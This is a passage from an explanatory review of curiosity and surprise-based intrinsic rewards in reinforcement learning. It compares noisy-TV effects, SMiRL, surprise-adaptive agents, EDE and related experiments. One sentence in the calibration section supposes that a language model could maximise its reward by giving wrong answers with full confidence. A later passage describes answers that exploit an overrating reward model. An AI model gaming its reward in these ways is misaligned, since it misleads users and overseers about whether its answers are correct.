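| Calibrated | 90% | 90% | 0.16 |
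| Calibrated | 50% | 50% | 0.28 |
| Overconfident | 90% | 50% | 0.38 |
| Overconfident | 99% | 50% | 0.49 |

At 90% confidence, the policy receives more than twice as much reward from an overconfident predictor as from a calibrated one. At a given confidence, lower accuracy raises the reward whenever qⁿ is greater than 1 − q, which for n = 4 means a confidence above about 72%. Below that level, the policy receives more reward when the prediction is right. The reward therefore leads the agent to situations where its predictor is overconfident, which are useful places to collect data because the predictor has the most to correct there.

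The reward does not solve the noisy TV problem, though, because noise is the best remaining source of reward once the predictor has learned everything it can. Suppose the delivery robot's predictor is perfectly calibrated. The robot earns 0.002 on average per visit to the corridor door that opens 999 times in 1,000, but 0.28 every time it looks at the screen with the fair coin flips, no matter how often it has looked before.

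Fernando and colleagues tested the rule on two simulated agents that share a circular track. Each agent can move left, move right or stay still, and it receives a signal when it crosses the other agent, a "shadow" that follows the other agent at a fixed distance, or a stationary object. People in a similar experiment spend most of their time interacting with each other, and the researchers wanted to see whether agents with this reward and no task would do the same. After each episode, they trained the predictor on the recorded signals with supervised learning and the policy with PPO.

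At first, the agents earned most of their reward from correct predictions, and later from errors made when the predictor was certain. In typical episodes, an agent crossed an object in a predictable way, moved off and came back to cross it again. The agents preferred each other's company only for a short period, around 200 rounds of training, whereas agents rewarded for imitating or influencing each other did come to prefer each other.

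Fernando and colleagues' explanation is that every predictor has limits, so a policy can always find surprises at those limits, with or without another agent present. Burda and colleagues described a similar trap, in which an agent gets stuck on something too hard for its network to learn. The experiment measured rewards and crossings, so it does not show whether the predictor became better calibrated by learning from its confident mistakes.

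This design depends on the policy not controlling the predictions. A language model that received the same reward for its own answers could earn the maximum of 1 every time by giving a wrong answer with full confidence. When the policy and the predictor are separate, the policy searches for errors and supervised learning removes them.

### Rewards for pleasant surprises

The errors so far have been wrong predictions of what will happen. An agent can also be wrong about how much reward it will get, and this kind of error has a sign. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes that agents should choose goals by the reward-prediction errors they expect to meet on the way, counting positive errors as gains and negative ones as losses. Each error is the reward just received plus the change in estimated value, so when the agent adds up the errors over an episode, discounting later ones,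 the estimates for all the states in between cancel. What remains is

(true value of the starting state) − (estimated value of the starting state)

as long as the estimate does not change during the episode. An agent that maximises this sum seeks out things that are better than it thinks. The next table compares the signed error with its absolute size for four errands the delivery robot might run, each with a single reward at the end.

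| Errand | Estimated reward | Actual reward | Average signed error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underrated | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Overrated | 5 | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| Well known | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Lottery | 5 | 0 or 10, with even odds | 0 | 5 |

An agent rewarded for absolute errors would keep returning to the lottery, as in the noisy-television problem, except that here the random outcomes are rewards. With signed errors, the good and bad surprises cancel out. Gershman adds that an agent drawn to errors of both signs may spend a lot of time in unpleasant states.

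In Gershman's proposal, the agent sets itself a goal and receives a reward for reaching it. The agent isn't surprised when it reaches a goal it already knows how to reach, or when it misses one it expected to miss. It should therefore pick goals it can reach but whose chances of success it has underestimated, then lose interest as its estimates become accurate. Gershman suggests also giving some weight to ordinary value, so that the agent doesn't neglect valuable things merely because it understands them.

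The main weakness is that the agent has little reason to correct its optimism. The robot would avoid finding out that an errand is overrated, because the discovery counts as a loss. Gershman uses this to explain why some people avoid information, such as those at risk of Huntington's disease who decline a genetic test. For a robot, an unchecked overestimate could be more dangerous than an underestimate. Predicting its own surprise is also difficult for the robot. If its value estimate already reflected everything it knew, it would expect zero error for every goal. The scheme needs an estimate that lags behind the agent's other knowledge, which is partly why Gershman holds it fixed while the agent pursues a goal. The proposal is a theory without experiments, and Gershman says it is not yet a practical algorithm.

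Parker and Sheppard (2025), in *Biasing Exploration towards Positive Error for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, tested a simpler use of signed errors, which leaves the task reward unchanged and uses the errors only to decide what to try. Their method, Positive Error Bias, stores the latest reward-prediction error Z for each action in each state. The agent is ε-greedy, but when it explores, it chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(Z(a)/τ) instead of uniformly. With τ at 0.4, the setting in most of the experiments, actions whose last errors were 1, 0 and −1 would have probabilities of about 92%, 7.5% and 0.6%.

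In a grid world, a prize worth 2 lay next to the start, and a prize worth 4 lay at the far end of a winding route. Positive Error Bias averaged more than 3.8 across 1,000 agents, while the average for ε-greedy agents was negative. On Mountain Car, with 20 agents per method, ε-greedy exploration learned almost nothing in 400 episodes, while Positive Error Bias began to improve after 200. Positive Error Bias also learned faster on CartPole, but the two methods tied on Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-part pendulum.

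The grid-world result may come more from novelty than from pleasant surprises. Every step in the grid gives a reward of −1 and all estimates start at 0, so the first try of an ordinary move produces an error of −1. Untried moves keep their initial Z of 0, which makes each about 12 times as likely to be chosen as a move the agent has tried once. Early in training, the method therefore works much like a bonus for untried actions. Parker and Sheppard compared it only with ε-greedy exploration, after tuning τ, so the experiments do not show whether it would beat a simple count of visits. In a game where every reward is 0 for hundreds of steps, the errors would all start at 0, and the agent would explore at random.

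## Seeking surprise and avoiding it, tested on the same tasks

An agent can also receive the opposite of a curiosity reward, which is highest where events are predictable. This differs from a calibration reward, which trains a model to judge its own predictions accurately. An agent can earn a reward for predictability by going somewhere predictable or by making its surroundings calmer. *SMiRL* (surprise minimizing reinforcement learning; Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) argues that the weather and other agents already supply constant novelty in the real world. Keeping things steady may therefore be harder than finding something new.

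### How surprise minimisation works

A SMiRL agent keeps a density model p, which estimates how probable each state is from the states seen so far in the current episode. Training works as follows:

1. At the start of each episode, reset the density model.
2. After each action, reward the agent with r = log p(s′), where s′ is the new state.
3. Add s′ to the record and refit the model.
4. Give the policy the current state, the model's parameters and the number of steps so far, and train it with an ordinary algorithm to maximise the total reward.

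The policy needs the model's parameters because the reward for a state depends on what the agent has already seen. Since the agent maximises total reward, it can accept unfamiliar states now to make later ones more familiar. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot that builds a shelter. The shelter is unfamiliar at first but later protects the robot from changing weather. They call −log p(s′) surprise, but it doesn't depend on which action led to the state, so it is closer to novelty within an episode.

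Suppose the delivery robot stands in a lobby where the wind blows a door open and shut at random, leaving it open half the time. The robot's density model starts by treating every frequency of open doors as equally likely. If the robot watches for 100 steps, it loses about 102 bits, the same amount a surprise-seeking robot would gain. If it sees the door open twice in the first four steps and then latches it shut for the other 96, it loses 19 bits in total. But if it faces a blank wall from the start and never sees an open door, it loses only 6.7 bits.

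### The dark room objection

The blank wall is an example of the dark room objection, which says that an agent whose only goal was to avoid surprise would find a dark room and stay there. Critics first raised it against the free energy principle, a neuroscience theory that says organisms act to minimise surprise in the long run. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a book review, quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's version of the objection, which concludes that there is more to life than minimising surprise.

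The usual reply is that surprise depends on the agent's model. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, point out that animals inherit expectations, such as not going hungry or thirsty, so most would find being shut in a dark room very surprising. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* accepts this reply. It rejects another, that agents leave the room because they are optimistic about what is outside, since an agent could be just as optimistic about sitting in the dark.

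A SMiRL agent has no inherited expectations to help it. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) makes this point about any reward that contains no preferences. Developers can add expectations, as Berseth and colleagues did by putting pictures of a desired Tetris board into the agent's record before play began. The agent then arranged its blocks in a similar pattern. But the developer has then specified the task through the pictures, and avoiding surprise is only a way of carrying it out.

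Berseth and colleagues instead restrict their method to unstable environments, which become disordered unless the agent acts skilfully. In Tetris, for example, an agent can't avoid surprise by facing a blank wall, because new blocks keep falling. To measure instability, they compared the entropy of the states visited by three agents: one that seeks novelty through random network distillation, one that uses SMiRL and one that acts at random. The table gives some of the differences in entropy from random play.

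| Game | Novelty-seeking agent | SMiRL agent |
|---|---|---|
| DefendTheLine (Doom) | −0.3 | −43.1 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 |
| Space Invaders | 1.9 | −10.2 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 |

Random play in Tetris produces almost as much variety as seeking novelty does, while avoiding surprise greatly reduces it. In Berzerk, random play is fairly predictable, and an agent has to explore deliberately to see much more variety. Berseth and colleagues therefore expected SMiRL to do well on games like Tetris and badly on most Atari games.

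### Tetris, fireballs and a cliff

Berseth and colleagues compared SMiRL with random network distillation and the intrinsic curiosity module, without giving any of these agents a task reward. In Tetris, the SMiRL agent learned to play without dying, about as well as an agent trained on the game's penalty for dying. The curious agents built increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows, and their scores got worse. In two Doom scenarios, the SMiRL agent learned to dodge fireballs. When a simulated humanoid was sliding towards a cliff, the SMiRL agent learned to brace itself against the ground at the edge, while the curious agents jumped off.

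These differences are large, but the researchers chose the environments for their instability and mostly measured deaths, damage and falls. An agent that keeps things as they are should do best on those measures.

A SMiRL agent may also fail to find a calm state that would earn it more reward. In one maze, enemies chased the agent, and a safe room lay behind doors that moved between episodes. SMiRL alone did not explore enough to reach the room, but it succeeded with an added bonus for rarely visited states. The two rewards can work together because conventional novelty bonuses compare a state with all the agent's past experience, while SMiRL compares it only with the current episode.

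In *Of Mice and Machines* (2025), researchers added the SMiRL reward to try to make a simulated agent wait at the entrance of its environment, as real mice did, but this did not produce the behaviour. They attribute the failure to SMiRL penalising surprise at every step, whether or not the surprise matters.

### An agent that chooses whether to seek or avoid surprise

If the right direction depends on the environment, an agent could try both. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that chooses at the start of each episode whether to receive log p(s′) or −log p(s′) as its reward. After the episode, it scores the choice by

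|H − H_random| / H_random

where H is the entropy of the states it visited and H_random is the entropy under random play. The agent usually picks the direction with the higher average score, but it adds a bonus for the direction it has tried less often. Suppose that random play gives an entropy of 50 bits, seeking surprise raises it to 60 and avoiding surprise lowers it to 20. The scores are then 0.2 and 0.6, so the agent learns to avoid surprise.

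They compared this adaptive agent with agents that always seek or always avoid surprise, with five runs per environment and no task reward. In Maze, the agent has to find a goal in a layout that never changes. In Butterflies, it has to catch butterflies that move at random.

| Environment | Always seeking | Always avoiding | Adaptive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, both sizes | finds the goal | stands still | seeks surprise, finds the goal |
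| Butterflies, 32 by 32 | avoids the butterflies | catches them | avoids surprise, catches over half |
| Butterflies, 10 by 10 | avoids the butterflies | catches most of them | seeks surprise, avoids the butterflies |
| Tetris | does not solve the game | solves it | avoids surprise, solves it |

Like a noisy TV, the butterflies are a source of unpredictability, which the agent can remove by catching them. A surprise-seeking agent leaves them alone because their movements keep the states varied.

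The adaptive agent made the wrong choice on the small Butterflies map because catching and avoiding butterflies changed the entropy by about the same amount. Hugessen and colleagues also varied the number of butterflies on the large map. When there were very many, even random play caught a lot of them, so avoiding them had the larger effect, and the adaptive agent avoided them. When there were very few, it caught almost all of them. At densities in between, it switched between catching and avoiding them. The scoring rule therefore selects for what the agent can influence, which may not be what its developers want.

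In Freeway and Breakout, two of the five simplified Atari games tested, the adaptive agent did about as well as an agent trained on the score. In the other three, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, an agent trained on the score had about the same entropy as one acting at random, so rewarding changes in entropy could teach an agent little about playing them. Space Invaders had looked suitable for SMiRL by Berseth and colleagues' measure, but an agent may be able to make a game more predictable without improving its score.

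### The same small worlds in 2026

Furutanpey and Dustdar object that switching between two opposite rewards keeps changing what the agent is trying to learn. Their method, PRIME, starts from a single target that covers both:

I(θ; S′) − λH(S′ | θ)

The first term is the expected information gain about the environment, and the second is a penalty for aleatoric uncertainty. With λ at 0.5, the delivery robot gets 1 bit the first time it tries a door that is either permanently locked or permanently unlocked, and nothing for trying it again. It loses half a bit every time it looks at the coin-flip screen. The robot should therefore explore while there is something to learn and avoid noise afterwards.

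They tested an approximation of this target on 10-by-10 versions of Butterflies and Maze, with 15 runs per method and the same settings in both. The maze column gives the highest success rate over any 20 episodes, averaged across runs.

| Reward | Butterflies caught per episode | Maze, peak success |
|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 2.29 | 0% |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 1% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 1.72 | 100% |
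| Random network distillation | 3.26 | 100% |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |
| Task reward | 4.11 | 93% |

SMiRL failed in the maze, and agents trained on ensemble disagreement caught fewer butterflies than agents that moved at random. But random network distillation, which only rewards novelty, did well in both environments. This weakens the case that an agent has to seek surprise in one and avoid it in the other. SMiRL's advantage on Butterflies was also small, since a policy with no information about the butterflies' positions would catch about 2.45 of them.

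PRIME probably succeeded with butterflies more by rewarding novelty than by avoiding noise. Its estimate of information gain was in practice a count of visits to each situation, and situations with different numbers of remaining butterflies were counted separately. Every catch therefore led to a situation the agent had visited less often.

All the agents with intrinsic rewards lost their skill in the maze late in training. PRIME's success rate ended at 4%, because an agent that knows the maze well has nothing more to learn from it. Furutanpey and Dustdar suggest saving the agent at its best point in training and then training that saved version on a task. They left a comparison with the surprise-adaptive agent for later work.

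### Avoiding surprise on unseen levels

None of these experiments compared training levels with unseen ones. Chen (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Generalization with Surprise Minimization*, did so on two Procgen games by adding a surprise-minimising bonus to PPO's task reward:

total reward = task reward + α log p(s)

The main version of the density model treats each greyscale pixel as a separate normal distribution, fitted to recent screens from many episodes. The bonus is therefore highest for screens that look like the recent average. In BossFight, the player dodges lasers and tries to destroy a spaceship, and the background is fairly still. There, the bonus raised the score on unseen levels throughout the test. In CoinRun, where the whole background shifts as the player moves, the bonus lowered the training score and left the score on unseen levels about the same.

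This fits the idea that avoiding surprise helps when the task is mainly to survive, but two games are very little evidence. The CoinRun baseline is also odd, because plain PPO averaged 9.37 on the test levels and only 7.78 on the training levels near the end of training. The bonus needed a different weight in each game, and the agent performed poorly when the bonus dominated the task reward. With a more complex density model, the agent learned CoinRun's training levels faster but did no better on the test levels.

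### Seeking uncertainty during training

The evidence that seeking uncertainty helps on unseen levels is stronger. Jiang and colleagues first use a 5-by-5 grid to show why it helps. In training, the agent always starts in one corner, and the goal is in an adjacent corner. In the test, the agent starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal. Each step subtracts 0.04 from the total reward, and reaching the goal adds 2.

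The agents stored a separate value for each square and action, so they could not generalise from one square to another. In 100 runs, ε-greedy agents learned the training task but often did badly from the new start. Other agents chose the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + c √(log t / N(s, a))

Here N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has already tried action a in state s, t is the number of steps it has taken so far, and c sets the strength of the bonus. These agents also reliably learned the best route from the new start. Squares that were useless for the training task were useful in the test, and only an agent that had explored them could know their values.

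EDE (exploration via distributional ensemble) applies this idea to neural networks. Each member of an ensemble predicts a range of possible returns for each action, in the form of quantiles. Epistemic uncertainty is the variance between members for the same quantile, averaged over quantiles. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variance across quantiles after averaging the members. Here is an example with two members and two quantiles:

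| Action | Member 1 | Member 2 | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 | 0 | 25 |
| B | 4 and 4 | 6 and 6 | 1 | 0 |

Both actions have an average estimate of 5. If the agent adds the standard deviation of its total uncertainty, A scores 10 and B scores 6, so it tries A, although the members already agree about it. If it adds only the epistemic part, A scores 5 and B scores 6, so it tries B. EDE uses the epistemic part. On Procgen, it also runs several copies of the agent with bonuses of different strengths to collect more varied experience.

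Jiang and colleagues trained EDE on all the Procgen games, using the standard easy setting and five runs per game. EDE's median score on the full range of levels was nearly three times that of QR-DQN, the algorithm it builds on. Its mean score was similar to that of IDAAC, the best earlier method. Exploring by total uncertainty did significantly worse on test levels than exploring by epistemic uncertainty alone. Two older methods that don't separate the two kinds of uncertainty did worse than a plain DQN, although both are competitive on Atari, where the agent trains and plays in the same environment.

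They also tested EDE on Crafter, a game that generates a new world for every episode. After a million steps, EDE scored 11.7%, compared with 4.3% for Rainbow, the algorithm they modified, and 4.6% for PPO. EDE differed from Rainbow only in how it explored. A method with a specialised network scored 12.1%. Since the supply of training worlds is practically unlimited, Crafter measures how quickly an agent learns across many worlds more than how well it generalises from a few.

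EDE is the main evidence that seeking uncertainty in training improves generalisation, and the small generalisation gap of ExpGen's exploring policy also supports this. But EDE leaves the task reward unchanged and uses uncertainty only to choose actions, so it does not show that rewarding surprise would work as well. EDE also needs more computation than its base algorithm and did not significantly improve results in some Procgen games.

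### Language models that avoid surprise

Entropy minimisation, a close counterpart to SMiRL for language models, trains a model to make its own answers more predictable without checking whether they are right. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), this can help if the model already gives good solutions a reasonable probability and its confidence tends to go with correctness. But it may eventually lead to overconfidence and worse reasoning. A model can also reach zero entropy by always giving the same answer, much as an agent can avoid surprise by staying in a dark room.

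*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the predictor's error from random network distillation as a penalty instead of a reward. A common way to improve answers is to generate several and keep the one that a reward model scores highest, but this can select a strange answer that the reward model overrates. The penalty makes such answers less likely to be chosen, because a large error suggests that an answer is unlike the data the predictor trained on. The paper reports that this can work for language models, although researchers have disagreed about how well such errors detect unfamiliar inputs. Unlike entropy minimisation, the penalty does not depend on the model's confidence in its answer.

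### People in front of a noisy TV

Modirshanechi and colleagues tested whether noise distracts people as it does curious agents. Their 57 participants moved between images by choosing one of three actions, and had to find a goal image five times. They knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but each participant could reach only one, and its value differed between participants. Of the 61 images, 50 belonged to a random region with no goals. Two of the three actions there led to another random image in the region, and the third led out.

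Participants whose goal paid 2 francs had good reason to keep looking for a better one. But they kept exploring the random region in every later round, and their searches did not get shorter. Some who had found the 4-franc goal also went back into the region, although they had nothing more to gain. Poor memory does not seem to explain this, because 30 of the 57 could later draw the whole route towards the goal.

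The researchers then fitted reinforcement learning models to the participants' choices. A model rewarded for novelty explained most people's behaviour best, ahead of models rewarded for information gain or surprise. By the fifth round it predicted more than 60% of actions, compared with 33% for guessing. An ideal agent seeking information gain would have lost interest in the region once it had learned how the region worked. A novelty reward fades slowly because, with 50 images, each one stays fairly rare for a long time.

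Modirshanechi and colleagues warn that their models, with about 30 parameters, summarise the behaviour and may not describe how people think. They also compare the random region to changing channels or scrolling through social media, which differs from passively watching static.

### Which environment favours which reward

In a simulation study, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, compared six intrinsic rewards in randomly generated environments, most with 100 states. They measured how many states an agent discovered, how accurately it learned the effects of its actions, and how evenly it visited all the states. The best reward depended on both the environment and the measure:

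| Environment | Result |
|---|---|
| Many paths lead into one room | Novelty discovered states fastest, because agents seeking surprise or information gain tried every action and often ended up in that room |
| One room has many exits | Surprise and information gain gave more accurate models, because novelty-seeking agents avoided going back to try every exit |
| Actions in one room have random results | Surprise-seeking agents stayed in the room and visited states unevenly |
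| Long corridor with no branches | Novelty was among the best rewards |
| Many branches | Novelty was among the worst for discovery and accuracy |

Across 135 more types of environment, information gain was usually best for discovery and accuracy, and novelty was best for visiting states evenly. An equal mix of the two came close to the best result on every measure and also helped agents collect task rewards. These agents always knew which state they were in and could compute information gain from simple counts, which an agent that sees only images cannot do. The study did not include a reward for avoiding surprise.

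*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an example showing that neither seeking nor avoiding surprise guarantees that an agent learns what matters. A machine has an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and turns off a random display, or play with the display, after which it can never inspect the machine. The first observation carries 2 bits of surprisal either way. After that, each look at the display adds 1 bit if the agent chose to play and nothing if it inspected.

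An agent rewarded for surprisal therefore plays. It will still notice if the alarm rings, but silence never proves that the alarm won't ring later. An agent rewarded for low surprisal inspects the machine, but mainly because this turns off the display. If inspecting left the display on and playing turned it off, a patient agent of either kind would make the opposite choice. Viteri and colleagues proved that undiscounted total information gain always favours a strictly more informative policy if there are finitely many possible environments and the prior rules none of them out.

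Avoiding surprise works best where disorder grows by itself and harms the agent, as in Tetris or at the edge of a cliff. Seeking novelty suits stable environments such as mazes, where an agent learns nothing unless it acts. If an environment mixes things the agent can learn with random noise, it is safer to reward information gain or epistemic uncertainty, provided the agent can estimate it well. In games like Seaquest, where skilled and random play produce about equally varied states, rewarding the agent for raising or lowering that variety is unlikely to help.
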